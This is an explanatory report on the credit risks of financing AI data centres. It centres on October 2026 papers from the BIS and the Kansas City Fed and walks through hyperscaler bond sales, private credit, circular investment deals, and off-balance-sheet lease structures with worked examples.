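# Credit risks of the AI build-out: the BIS and Kansas City Fed analyses of October 2026

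## What did the BIS and the Kansas City Fed publish in October 2026?

The AI build-out is the construction of data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). These buildings house servers with specialised chips for training and running AI models, along with the power supply and cooling the servers need. The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They used to pay for data centres mostly out of their own earnings, but they now borrow for a growing share of the cost, and other firms are borrowing too. Their lenders take on credit risk, the risk that a borrower does not repay in full and on time.

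In October 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City both published papers on the financial risks of the AI build-out. The BIS is an organisation of central banks in Basel, Switzerland, and the Kansas City Fed is a regional arm of the US central bank.

The BIS published *Building AI on credit* on 27 October as number 140 in its series of short papers, the BIS Bulletins. The listed author is Egemen Eren, a member of the BIS staff. Eren (2026) claims that capital expenditure (capex) on AI is growing fast, and that companies finance a rising share of it with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. In an off-balance-sheet arrangement, a company uses an asset while another entity records most of the debt that paid for it. The "structures and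 spillovers" of the subtitle are the ways companies put this borrowing together and the ways its effects reach other borrowers, lenders and markets.

The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations*, by Padma Sharma and Pierce George, argues that the financial risks of AI investment go beyond short-term price distortions and "may entail significant long-term structural shifts". Sharma and George observe that this investment now involves a broad range of industries, financial institutions and markets. It has made investors exuberant, but it has also raised concerns about a disorderly repricing, a sudden fall in asset prices when many holders want to sell and few want to buy.

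Eren's claim is about the present, so bond sales, company accounts and loan records can confirm or refute it, at least as far as borrowers disclose them. Sharma and George claim only that a long-term shift may occur. No statistic from 2026 can show that it will, so readers have to judge whether the mechanism they propose is plausible.

Both series publish short papers rather than exhaustive studies. BIS Bulletins are technical papers on topical subjects, and the one that opened the BIS's run of AI papers in January 2026 is eight pages long. The Kansas City Fed describes its series as "snapshots" of its latest findings and perspectives, and articles can be as short as four pages. Its *Economic Bulletin Archive* lists the Sharma and George paper under banking and finance.

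### What the two institutions do, and what a staff paper is worth

Central banks own the BIS and deposit money with it. It also collects statistics on international lending and hosts the committees in which central banks and other regulators agree on common standards. The best known committee, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, sets out how much capital banks should hold against their loans. National authorities decide whether to turn those standards into law. The BIS supervises no commercial bank and cannot order a technology company to disclose a lease, so Fortune (2026) overstates its role a little in calling it the financial system's "most authoritative watchdog". Its influence comes from its data and from central bankers reading its work.

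The Kansas City Fed is one of twelve regional Reserve Banks which, together with the Board of Governors in Washington, make up the Federal Reserve. It serves the seven-state Tenth District, where it supervises banks, lends to them when they need short-term funds, and surveys farm lenders, manufacturers and energy firms. It also organises the yearly Jackson Hole symposium for central bankers. Its president takes part in the meetings that set US interest rates and votes one year in three. Economists at the Reserve Banks often write about national questions, such as data-centre finance.

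The BIS has little official power and the Kansas City Fed has more, but neither used any of it in October. A BIS Bulletin carries a standard notice that its views belong to the authors and are "not necessarily the views of the BIS". The same understanding applies to research by Reserve Bank staff. Official acts include a vote on interest rates, a rule on bank capital or an order to a particular bank. Neither paper requires banks to hold more capital against loans to data centres.

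The papers are more than private opinion. The BIS Bulletins have two editors, and Pablo Hernández de Cos, the head of the BIS, commented on the bulletin of 1 October, according to its acknowledgements. Senior people evidently see some of this work before it appears. But commenting on a paper doesn't amount to endorsing it, so a headline such as "the BIS warns" overstates the authority of a staff bulletin.

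More authoritative statements show that the concern reaches beyond research departments. In August 2026 the president of the Kansas City Fed, Jeff Schmid, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail, a phrase from the 2008 crisis for firms so central that governments felt forced to rescue them. The Next Web's *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'* (2026) reports that Schmid also thought policymakers should start discussing the industry's size at the level of the whole economy. Those were Schmid's own words, and the staff paper published two months later does not commit Schmid to anything or carry Schmid's authority. On 13 November the Board of Governors published its half-yearly Financial Stability Report, which is an official document. A Chinese-language summary, *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), reports that the people the Fed surveyed for it mentioned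 AI more often than any other risk, though this finding only describes their concerns and is not binding on anyone.

### The parts of a loan

One hypothetical loan can introduce the few terms used in the debate over AI borrowing. Suppose a company wants a data centre that costs $100 million. Its shareholders put in $20 million, and an insurance company lends the other $80 million for five years.

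The company is the borrower and the insurer is the lender. The loan's maturity is the date the $80 million is due, though people also use the word for the length of the loan, as in "a five-year maturity". The building and its chips are the collateral, property that the lender may seize and sell if the borrower defaults, that is, misses a payment or breaks another important term of the loan.

The insurer could have lent to the US government instead, with almost no risk of default. If a five-year government bond pays 4% a year and the company pays 6.5%, the credit spread is the difference, 2.5 percentage points. On $80 million, that gives the insurer an extra $2 million a year for taking credit risk.

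A rough formula connects the spread to that risk. If *p* is the chance of default in a given year and *L* is the fraction of the loan that the lender would lose in a default, then the lender breaks even against the government bond when

spread ≈ *p* × *L*.

If the insurer expects to lose a quarter of its money in a default, a spread of 2.5% covers a default chance of 10% a year, since 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. Lenders want to make a profit, so a 2.5% spread normally means they think the chance of default is below 10%. A rising spread means that lenders see more risk, are less willing to take it, or are being asked for more money than they want to lend at the old price. Rating agencies also sort borrowers by default risk. Borrowers rated investment grade are considered unlikely to default and pay lower spreads.

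Suppose the company pays all its interest for five years, then sells the data centre and closes down. How much each side gets depends on the sale price.

| Sale price | Lender receives | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $80 million | $120 million |
| $100 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| $90 million | $80 million | $10 million |
| $60 million | $60 million | nothing |

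Shareholders absorb the first losses and collect all of the gains. If AI does very well, they make six times their money and the insurer gets back only what it lent. If the building loses a tenth of its value, the shareholders lose half of their stake and the insurer loses nothing. The insurer loses money only if the price falls below $80 million. At $60 million, the shareholders have lost everything and the insurer has lost $20 million, a quarter of the loan.

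This is why a shareholder in a data centre cares about how large the profits could be, while a lender to the same data centre cares about how bad things could get before the collateral no longer covers the debt.

The sale in the fifth year also obscures refinancing risk, the risk that a company cannot replace a maturing loan with a new one on terms it can afford. Many companies plan to repay large loans this way rather than from savings or by selling the asset. A company whose data centre has paying tenants can still default if its loan matures when nobody wants to lend.

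Losses on loans can also do wider damage than losses on shares, because many lenders are themselves in debt. In an opinion piece on interest.co.nz, Brian Judge complains that most discussion of an AI bust has focused on the stock market when credit markets are the bigger risk. Judge fears a repeat of 2007, when doubts about the quality of loans dried up short-term funding and borrowers had to sell into a falling market. Judge argues from how modern finance works and does not measure how much AI debt is held by lenders that fragile. Still, the argument explains why institutions responsible for financial stability would look beyond share prices.

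### The earlier BIS papers

Bulletin 140 had several forerunners. On 7 January 2026 Iñaki Aldasoro, Sebastian Doerr and Daniel Rees published *Financing the AI boom*, Bulletin 120. They expected AI firms' investment needs to outgrow operating cash flow and push the firms into debt. They also expected a fast-growing role for private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds and other non-banks and not traded on public markets. They thought the risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate", provided that AI firms met high expectations for their earnings. They also noted that share prices had run far ahead of the pricing of debt. Some gap is natural, because only shareholders collect in the $200 million case, but they took its size as a sign of how much depended on those earnings.

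On 16 March, the BIS's Quarterly Review included a box, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), on borrowing that does not appear in the hyperscalers' own accounts. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers' Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) attributes the box to Eren, who also worked on the October bulletin, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov. The box describes a common arrangement in which a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists to own an asset and borrow against it, acquires or develops the data centre. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and the SPV uses the rent to pay its lenders. Eren, Krohn and Todorov call this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler's obligation works much like a debt. They also found that credit default swap spreads had risen, especially for hyperscalers with lower credit ratings. A credit default swap pays out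 if a particular borrower defaults, so its price reflects the market's current estimate of credit risk.

The BIS's Annual Economic Report, its flagship publication, followed on 28 June and carries more weight than a signed bulletin. It compares the AI boom with earlier investment booms, which it says ended in a reversal of investment, "inducing economy-wide recessions" (quoted in Fortune). Constantin (2026), in *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*, adds that the report flagged two weak points in the financing: circular deals, and assets that borrowers had pledged to lenders without proper disclosure.

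Bulletin 130, *AI and the global economy* (2026), followed a month later, on 28 July. Written for central banks, it covers AI's wider economic effects and describes the investment surge as "increasingly debt-financed". Bulletin 137, *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), was published on 1 October and measures how often AI firms invest in one another. Between 2021 and 2025, 55.2% of incoming investment in AI firms came from other AI firms. Of the money in these deals, 46.4% passed between firms that also had a supply relationship. This is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Frost and colleagues see ordinary business reasons for it, such as securing scarce inputs, but they also think it makes the sector less transparent.

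The change from "moderate" in January to "recessions" in June is weak evidence that the BIS became more worried. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees made the January judgement in their own names, while the June one came from the BIS's main report and concerned how past booms ended, not how likely this one is to end the same way. The factual accounts are more consistent. In January, the three economists expected a shift from cash to debt, and by late October Eren was describing that shift as under way.

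### How the two October papers differ

Eren's bulletin is relevant to the lender in the $80 million loan. It covers how the borrowing is structured and whom it affects: which company is the borrower on paper, what a hyperscaler has promised in the background, and who else is harmed if the payments stop.

The title of Sharma and George's paper sets aside, without denying, the concern that shares are too expensive, which has been the main subject of public argument about AI and finance. A valuation distortion is temporary, because prices that drift away from what the assets will earn eventually return, perhaps violently. A structural shift, in the ordinary economic sense, is a change that remains after prices have settled, for instance in which industries the economy depends on or in who does the lending.

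Either concern could materialise without the other. The build-out could leave the financial system more fragile even if AI borrowers repaid every loan on time. A wave of defaults on data-centre debt could also hurt the insurers and funds that hold it, yet have little effect ten years later.

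## Where does the money for AI building come from?

The hyperscalers still pay for most of their data centres out of what they earn, but the share they borrow has more than tripled since 2024. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, compared the yearly increase in debt at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle with their capex. New debt equalled 9% of capex in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. That fits Eren's claim that a rising share of AI investment is funded by long-term debt.

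Borrowing rose more steeply in dollars than as a share of capex, because capex itself roughly doubled over the same period. FactSet's growth rates imply that the five companies spent about $225 billion in fiscal 2024, 9% of which is about $20 billion. In the twelve months to May 2026 they spent about $490 billion, 32% of which is nearly $160 billion. On this rough calculation, their yearly borrowing grew about eightfold.

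FactSet puts capex at more than $690 billion for fiscal 2026, compared with $95 billion in fiscal 2020. According to PIMCO, a large bond investor, analysts' average estimate for 2026 rose from roughly $480 billion at the start of the year to nearly $690 billion, and their estimate for 2027 is $870 billion. Some of the increase comes from higher prices, especially for memory chips, so the extra money buys less computing than it seems to.

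What companies buy also matters to lenders. FactSet expects processors and servers to make up about 60% of data-centre capex in 2026, up from about 43% in 2022. Servers have to be replaced every few years, while buildings can last for decades. So a growing share of capex will recur, and it will be harder to cut later without letting data centres deteriorate.

### Cash from operations

Operating cash flow is the cash that a company's business brings in after it has paid its running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after capex as well:

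free cash flow = operating cash flow − capex.

A company uses free cash flow to pay dividends, buy back shares or repay debt. If free cash flow is negative, the company has to borrow, sell new shares or spend its savings.

In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees tracked these figures for the same five hyperscalers and found that free cash flow had recently dropped below capex. By the formula above, this happens whenever capex takes more than half of operating cash flow, so the companies could still have had plenty of cash left over. But the amount was shrinking, and by July 2026 FactSet expected fiscal 2026 free cash flow to be near zero or negative at Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and clearly positive only at Alphabet and Microsoft.

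Even Microsoft's figure may be misleading because, according to FactSet, the company relies more than the others on finance leases, which are long leases that work much like buying on credit. A company that leases a building this way doesn't pay the price up front, so its free cash flow looks better than that of a company that bought the same building with cash.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still report a healthy profit. The reason is depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading an asset's cost over the years of its use. Suppose a company brings in $60 billion a year from its operations and spends $70 billion a year on chips that last five years. It borrows the missing $10 billion every year. But in the first year it deducts only a fifth of the cost of the chips, $14 billion, from its profit. Leaving out interest and taxes, and supposing that it owned no older equipment,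 its accounts develop like this:

| Year | Operating cash flow | Capex | Depreciation | Profit | Total borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 billion | $70 billion | $14 billion | $46 billion | $10 billion |
| 2 | $60 billion | $70 billion | $28 billion | $32 billion | $20 billion |
| 3 | $60 billion | $70 billion | $42 billion | $18 billion | $30 billion |
| 4 | $60 billion | $70 billion | $56 billion | $4 billion | $40 billion |
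| 5 | $60 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion | $50 billion |

By the fifth year the company is deducting the cost of five years' worth of chips, and its profit is gone. Companies buy chips to increase their income, but just to earn $46 billion again in the fifth year, this one would need an operating cash flow of $116 billion, nearly double its starting level. So a fast-growing builder's early profits are a poor guide to whether it can repay its loans, which depends on how much cash the new equipment brings in.

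In its fiscal year to May 2025, Oracle made a net profit of $12.4 billion, but its free cash flow was slightly negative because its capex of $21.2 billion exceeded its operating cash flow of $20.8 billion. The gap then widened. FactSet reports that Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of new equity in fiscal 2026, and planned to raise roughly another $40 billion in fiscal 2027, about half of it as debt. Much of this money pays for computing capacity that Oracle has promised to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 9 July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, citing the surge in capex, the negative free cash flow and the dependence on a few customers.

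Oracle is an outlier, however. At the other four hyperscalers, total debt is around or below one year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a common yardstick for judging a company's debt. According to 樊's summary of the Fed's November report, until 2026 strong cash flows kept down the amount the hyperscalers as a group had to borrow for a given level of investment.

### Corporate bonds

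A corporate bond is a loan that a company divides into tradable pieces and sells to investors. The BIS box of March 2026 identifies bonds as the hyperscalers' main source of outside money. According to IESE Business School, their bond sales rose from $20 billion to $109 billion in 2025, with about $90 billion of that coming late in the year.

Sales then accelerated. Ma (2026), in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*, cites an S&P Global count showing that hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had sold $225 billion of bonds by the middle of 2026, 973.7% more than a year earlier. The percentage is accurate but a little misleading, because it implies sales of only about $21 billion in the first half of 2025, before the late rush that IESE describes. S&P projects sales of $400 billion for all of 2026, which would be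 a large but somewhat less than fourfold rise from the 2025 total.

Estimates of AI-related debt for 2026 range from about $230 billion to more than $680 billion, mainly because they count different things. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports the central bank's figure for hyperscalers' bonds alone. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) collects several market estimates. Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) reports the Federal Reserve's count, which includes all debt tied to "advanced computing", whoever the borrower is.

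| What the figure covers | Debt issued in 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of the five hyperscalers | $228–296 billion, full year | EconoTimes |
| Hyperscalers' bonds, Bank of England | over $305 billion, full year | EconoTimes |
| Bonds of hyperscalers and related companies, S&P Global | $225 billion by mid-year, on pace for $400 billion | Ma |
| AI-related investment-grade bonds | about $368 billion | EconoTimes |
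| Debt tied to advanced computing, Federal Reserve | over $680 billion by October | Lichtenberg |

Most of these figures are compatible. S&P reached $400 billion by extrapolating from the first half's pace, but some borrowers planned to slow down. FactSet reported in July that Oracle was not expected to issue more debt in calendar 2026. The Fed's total is higher because it includes chip makers, data-centre developers and borrowers with weaker ratings. Some of those weaker-rated borrowers are neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI computing and usually borrow heavily to buy chips. PIMCO notes that they raise money in the high-yield market, where companies rated below investment grade pay more to borrow.

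According to EconoTimes, the Fed's total includes public bond sales and private sales under Rule 144A, which lets companies sell securities to large institutions without a full public registration. It excludes placements that companies negotiate directly with a few investors under a different exemption, Section 4(a)(2). This omission could be large because private credit relies on direct negotiation.

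The Fed's figures are the most useful for tracking change over time because they use one definition throughout. Borrowers issued $130 billion of such debt in all of 2023 and more than five times as much by October 2026. Advanced computing's share of investment-grade bonds issued by nonfinancial companies rose from less than 6% to about 31%. The Bank of England's 8% is not directly comparable because it measures the hyperscalers alone against investment-grade issuance worldwide.

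A company's yearly bond sales are also different from its total debt, though figures above $800 billion have been reported for both. Lichtenberg quotes Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, as expecting the debt on the balance sheets of the seven largest AI firms to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026. That total includes debt from earlier years. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) puts AI-linked borrowing above $800 billion "in 2026", which appears to mean new borrowing in that year alone. Adding the two figures would count some debts twice.

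If the five hyperscalers sell $228 billion to $296 billion of bonds and spend $690 billion on capex, the bonds will equal 33% to 43% of that spending. That range is a little above FactSet's 32%, as expected, because companies use some new bonds to repay old ones and FactSet counts only the increase in debt.

Most of the bonds sold in 2025 had maturities of more than five years, according to the BIS box. Long maturities reduce refinancing risk, but investors are lending for longer than many of the chips will stay in use. This may not matter much for a hyperscaler's ordinary bonds, because the company can repay them from all its income, including income from advertising, online shopping or office software, but a neocloud has little income besides the rent on its chips.

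### Private credit

Private credit funds raise money from investors such as pension funds and insurers, negotiate loans directly with companies, and usually hold the loans until they are repaid. They can tailor a loan to the risks of a construction project and agree on it faster than a company can arrange a bond sale. This makes them well suited to financing data centres, including projects that a hyperscaler rents through an SPV.

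*Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, gives the best-known estimate of private credit's role. It uses data from PitchBook, a company that tracks private deals, and covers borrowers that PitchBook classifies under "Artificial Intelligence", "Big Data" or "Cloud Tech". By the time the bulletin appeared in January 2026, outstanding private loans to these borrowers had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, and their share of all private credit loans had risen from less than 1% to almost 8%. Funds lent these borrowers over $40 billion in 2025.

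The selection is both too wide and too narrow to measure the AI build-out. A "Big Data" company may sell software and own no data centre, while a separate company that owns one large data centre could be missing if PitchBook files it under property. The average loan in the sample was $169 million, far less than the cost of a hyperscaler's campus. The $200 billion is therefore a fair measure of lending to AI-related companies but a rough measure of data-centre construction.

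Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees also estimated that these loans would reach $300–600 billion by 2030. They took forecasts in which AI investment grows by 50% to 300% and assumed that lending would grow at the same rate. A 50% increase would take the loans from $200 billion to $300 billion, but a 300% increase would take them to $800 billion. Their upper figure of $600 billion is an increase of only 200%. The estimate could easily be too low even apart from this, because it keeps private credit's share of the funding constant, while they argue in the bulletin that private credit's role is growing rapidly.

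Spending also appears to be rising much faster than in the analyst forecasts that the three economists cited in January. Those forecasts were for yearly spending on US data centres to rise by between $100 billion and $225 billion over five years. FactSet's figures imply that the capex of the five hyperscalers will rise by more than $300 billion in fiscal 2026 alone. The comparison is loose, since hyperscalers also build abroad and buy things other than data centres.

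No figure for late 2026 closely matches the January one. The Fed estimates that borrowers owe more than $1.1 trillion in public debt tied to advanced computing. Lichtenberg reports that, according to the Fed, private credit deals make the total harder to measure. The growth of private credit since 2024 is therefore much less certain than the growth of bonds.

#### Do share prices and loan prices disagree?

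Bulletin 120's evidence that share prices had run far ahead of the pricing of debt is a comparison of loan terms:

| Average private credit loan | AI-related borrowers | Other borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $169 million | $90 million |
| Share secured by collateral | 46% | 48% |
| Maturity | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Spread over a benchmark interest rate | 6.2 percentage points | 6.1 percentage points |

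The loans are almost identical except in size. The small difference in spreads stays insignificant after the economists adjust for loan terms and the borrower's age and location. Lenders therefore seem to regard an AI company as an average risk, while shareholders pay prices that only make sense if AI companies earn unusually large profits. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees conclude that lenders may be underestimating risks or shareholders may be overestimating future cash flows.

 

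But both groups could be right, since lenders don't share in the gains. If a company has an ordinary chance of failing and a small chance of becoming a giant, its loan spread should be ordinary and its share price should be high.

The comparison also mixes different kinds of companies. The borrowers in the loan data are mostly small or medium-sized, while the high valuations that worry central banks belong mainly to very large companies that issue bonds worth tens of billions. The finding is a good reason to check how carefully funds assess AI borrowers, but it is weak evidence that funds have mispriced the loans.

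### New shares

A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money, but its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company. In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees doubted that selling new shares would be a timely or cheap way to fund AI projects, because AI companies' valuations were volatile and share sales can be costly.

Five months later, in June, Alphabet, the parent company of Google, announced a plan to sell $80 billion of shares, and it raised the total to $84.75 billion a day later. FactSet calls this the largest equity transaction by a listed company. Alphabet set aside $44.75 billion for general purposes such as AI capital spending, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company Warren Buffett used to run. The other $40 billion comes from gradual share sales and mainly covers the taxes due when employees receive shares. This helps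 the build-out indirectly, because Alphabet can keep cash it would otherwise have spent on those taxes.

The hyperscalers raised almost no money from new shares in 2024 but a substantial amount in 2026, nearly all of it by Alphabet and Oracle. This helps lenders, because each dollar a company raises from shareholders instead of borrowing makes its existing debt slightly safer.

FactSet thinks the hyperscalers also had a reason to hurry. It expected the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI to go public in 2026 and 2027, and investors have limited money for AI shares. Both developers are also among the hyperscalers' largest customers, so much of the money the developers raise from selling shares can go to a cloud company as payment for computing.

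### Suppliers and customers

Some customers pay for computing in advance, and the hyperscalers can use that money to build. FactSet puts the companies' own capex plans for calendar 2026 at close to $800 billion, including these prepayments and finance leases. Long contracts also help builders borrow, even without prepayment, because builders can show lenders the promised income.

Suppliers put in money too, usually by buying shares in a customer. This is the circular financing that has attracted so much suspicion. An agreement that Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced in November 2025 is a fairly simple example:

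1. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion.
2. Anthropic committed itself to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.
3. Microsoft provides that capacity with Nvidia's chips, so some of the money Anthropic pays to Microsoft goes on to Nvidia.

Nvidia and Microsoft thus help to pay for purchases of their own products. But the two investments add up to at most $15 billion, half of what Anthropic promised to spend. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers, other investors or lenders. Most of the argument over circular deals is about that remainder. The deal looks like a supplier backing a promising client if paying customers provide the rest, but if more suppliers provide it, they are partly funding the demand for computing themselves.

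#### How common are circular deals?

In Bulletin 137, Frost and colleagues call an investment relationship between two AI firms circular if one of the firms also supplied the other at any time between 2021 and 2025. The investor may be the supplier, the customer or both. This definition is broader than the usual one in the press, which requires the investment and the purchase to be part of the same agreement.

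The analysis began with 1,246 AI firms, from chip makers to companies that sell finished applications. Investment deals came from PitchBook and commercial relationships from FactSet, and researchers checked for missing links by hand. This produced 972 investment relationships between AI firms. Only some were circular, and in 64% of those, the investor supplied the firm it invested in, as Microsoft does with Anthropic.

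Deals between AI firms made up 55.2% of the value of all deals in which AI firms received investment. They made up a smaller share, 28.7%, of the value of all deals in which AI firms invested, because AI firms also put money into many other kinds of business.

Circular deals, in which the two AI firms also trade with each other, made up 16.1% of deals between AI firms by number but 46.4% by value. The average circular deal was therefore about four and a half times as large as the average non-circular one. Deals between AI firms accounted for 55.2% of all the investment that AI firms received, so circular deals accounted for roughly a quarter of it.

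That quarter is probably too high an estimate of suppliers' money. PitchBook doesn't show how much each investor contributed to a deal, so Frost and colleagues had to count the whole value of a funding round as circular if even one of the AI investors traded with the recipient. If a chip maker puts $1 billion into a $10 billion round and pension funds put in the rest, all $10 billion counts. Large rounds tend to have more investors and so are more likely to include a supplier, which could also explain part of the difference in size.

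The method can also miss circular money because it looks at pairs of firms. It detects a loop that runs through a third company only if the investor and the recipient also trade directly. Investment deals also include takeovers, in which the money goes to the previous owners and doesn't fund any building. The bulletin gives good evidence that AI firms are closely entangled, but it can't be used to work out what share of data-centre construction was paid for by suppliers.

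#### Why firms make these deals

Suppliers have ordinary reasons to finance their customers. Frost and colleagues draw on research about trade credit, in which a seller lets a buyer pay later. A cloud company can see how intensively an AI developer uses its servers and how quickly that use is growing, while a bank has to rely on what the developer chooses to show it. The supplier may therefore recognise a good or failing borrower before anyone else.

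Companies also make these deals because advanced chips and data centres with enough electricity are scarce, and a firm that can't get them can't grow. A customer that invests in its supplier may help to pay for a new plant and secure a place in the queue. An AI developer that accepts money from a chip maker may hope for a place in the queue too. Omar Rajjoub, a wealth manager quoted by the technology news site Built In, describes such deals as a way for a company to secure its growth by financing it on its own terms. The deals are legal and fairly old. Makers of telecom equipment lent money to their buyers in the late 1990s.

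#### Inflated demand and double pledges

Problems arise when outsiders mistake a supplier's own money for independent demand. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a neocloud, which spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and, before other costs, a $7 billion profit. But it has only got back the cash it invested, so in effect it has traded chips that cost $3 billion to make for a stake in the neocloud.

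If the neocloud finds tenants, the stake may be a bargain. If it doesn't, the chip maker loses the $3 billion it spent making the chips and also has to write off a stake it recorded at $10 billion. In the meantime, investors may have bid up the chip maker's shares because sales were growing, and lenders may have financed more data centres because demand for chips looked strong.

The BIS's Annual Economic Report says such arrangements account for "a sizable share of sector-wide financing and forward revenue", according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Spending May Not Be Sustainable*. Forward revenue is what firms expect from contracts they have already signed. In July 2026 the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul also cited circular equity ties as one reason to question whether the boom can last, as PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* reports. Neither statement shows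 that most demand is artificial, since a developer with hundreds of millions of users needs computing regardless of who its shareholders are.

The Annual Economic Report raises the more specific danger that a borrower might pledge the same asset to several lenders, because firms typically disclose little about the terms of these deals. Suppose a neocloud owns chips worth $100 million and borrows $70 million against them from one fund, then another $70 million from a second fund that doesn't know about the first. Each fund believes it could recover its money even if the chips lost 30% of their value, but the neocloud owes the two funds $140 million in total. If it defaults and the chips sell for $90 million, a first fund with the prior claim gets its $70 million back and the second gets $20 million.

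Lenders can protect themselves against this with public registers of pledged property and contract terms that forbid a second pledge. These defences work less well when chips sit in another company's building, a subsidiary holds the title, and the loan agreement is private, because it is harder for the lender to see who owns what. The BIS describes the risk but, in the passage PYMNTS quotes, does not give the number of cases in which it has happened.

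Chip makers sometimes also guarantee the value of the chips that secure a customer's loan. According to 樊, the Fed's November report notes that chip designers and hyperscalers often make equity investments alongside these loans, and that they may be much more exposed to a downturn than their balance-sheet liabilities suggest. If AI demand fell, a chip maker in this position would lose sales and its stake in the customer would lose value. At the same time, lenders would call on its guarantee as used chips got cheaper.

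## How can a company build a data centre without showing the debt as its own?

A technology company that needs a data centre can have a special purpose vehicle (SPV) own it and borrow to pay for it. The lenders then have a claim on the SPV, while the technology company owes only rent.

In the October bulletin Eren refers to "complex off-balance sheet arrangements", and the March box that Eren wrote with Krohn and Todorov describes the common pattern. With invented numbers, for a site that costs $10 billion, it goes roughly like this:

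1. A technology company and an investment fund set up the SPV. The fund holds most of the shares and the technology company holds a minority. An SPV that several companies own and run together is a joint venture.
2. The owners put in $1 billion of equity.
3. The technology company signs a lease that will pay the SPV $1 billion a year once the site is ready.
4. With that lease in hand, the SPV borrows the other $9 billion, typically through a private placement with a few large investors.
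5. The SPV builds the data centre, and the technology company moves in.
6. The rent covers the interest and gradually repays the debt. Whatever is left goes to the owners.

Instead of a lease, some technology companies sign a capacity offtake agreement, which is a long-term commitment to buy or reserve electricity and computing capacity. The company buys what a data centre produces rather than controlling a particular building, as a tenant would. Lenders care less about this difference than about whether the company has to pay even when it doesn't need the capacity.

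Lenders may still worry that the tenant will leave before the SPV has repaid them. A residual value guarantee reduces this risk. It is a promise by a party with good credit, often the tenant, to make up the difference if the site is worth less than an agreed sum on a set date. According to the BIS box, guarantees from highly rated hyperscalers, together with the collateral, sometimes give an SPV's debt the features of investment-grade debt.

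The technology company pays its share of the equity at the start and then $1 billion a year, instead of spending $10 billion during construction. The promised annual payments are the "shadow borrowing" that Eren, Krohn and Todorov describe.

A lease can be easier to get out of than a loan. 张 reports in *国际清算银行：AI泡沫与“循环融资”崩塌，或成全球金融体系最大风险之一* that the BIS's Annual Economic Report describes outside companies building data centres and leasing them to hyperscalers on long contracts with exit clauses. How much debt the hyperscaler has avoided depends largely on those clauses and on what it must pay to use them.

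### What the accounting rules count

At least part of an "off-balance-sheet" arrangement usually appears in the technology company's accounts before long. Under US accounting rules, how much appears depends mostly on judgements about who controls the SPV, how long the lease lasts, and how likely the company is to pay on a guarantee.

A company that controls the SPV must consolidate it, which means adding all of the SPV's assets and debts to its own accounts. Under the test in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, a company consolidates the SPV if it both directs the activities that matter most to the SPV's economic performance and either bears its losses or has a right to its benefits. A company that owns 20% of the shares may therefore have to consolidate, while one that owns 80% might not have to. If the contracts give the important decisions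 to one party and most of the risk to another, it is possible that nobody consolidates.

A tenant that doesn't consolidate the SPV still has to record its lease. Once it can use the site, it adds a liability equal to the present value of the rent, that is, the future payments reduced for the time until they fall due. It counts only the years it is committed to, plus any extension it is "reasonably certain" to take up. At an interest rate of 6%, the hypothetical $10 billion site could appear in the technology company's accounts in very different ways:

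| Arrangement | Liability the technology company records |
|---|---|
| It owns the site and borrows $9 billion | $9 billion |
| An SPV borrows the $9 billion, and the company consolidates the SPV | $9 billion |
| It rents the site for 20 years | $11.5 billion |
| It rents the site for 4 years, with options to extend | $3.5 billion |

The 20-year lease produces a larger liability than the loan because the rent also has to pay the SPV's owners. The SPV alone therefore does little to reduce the company's reported liabilities, and most of the reduction comes from the short lease.

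A tenant that gives a residual value guarantee adds to its lease liability only the amount it will probably have to pay. In accounting, "probable" means likely, so a tenant with a 30% chance of paying $3 billion adds nothing, even though its expected cost is $900 million.

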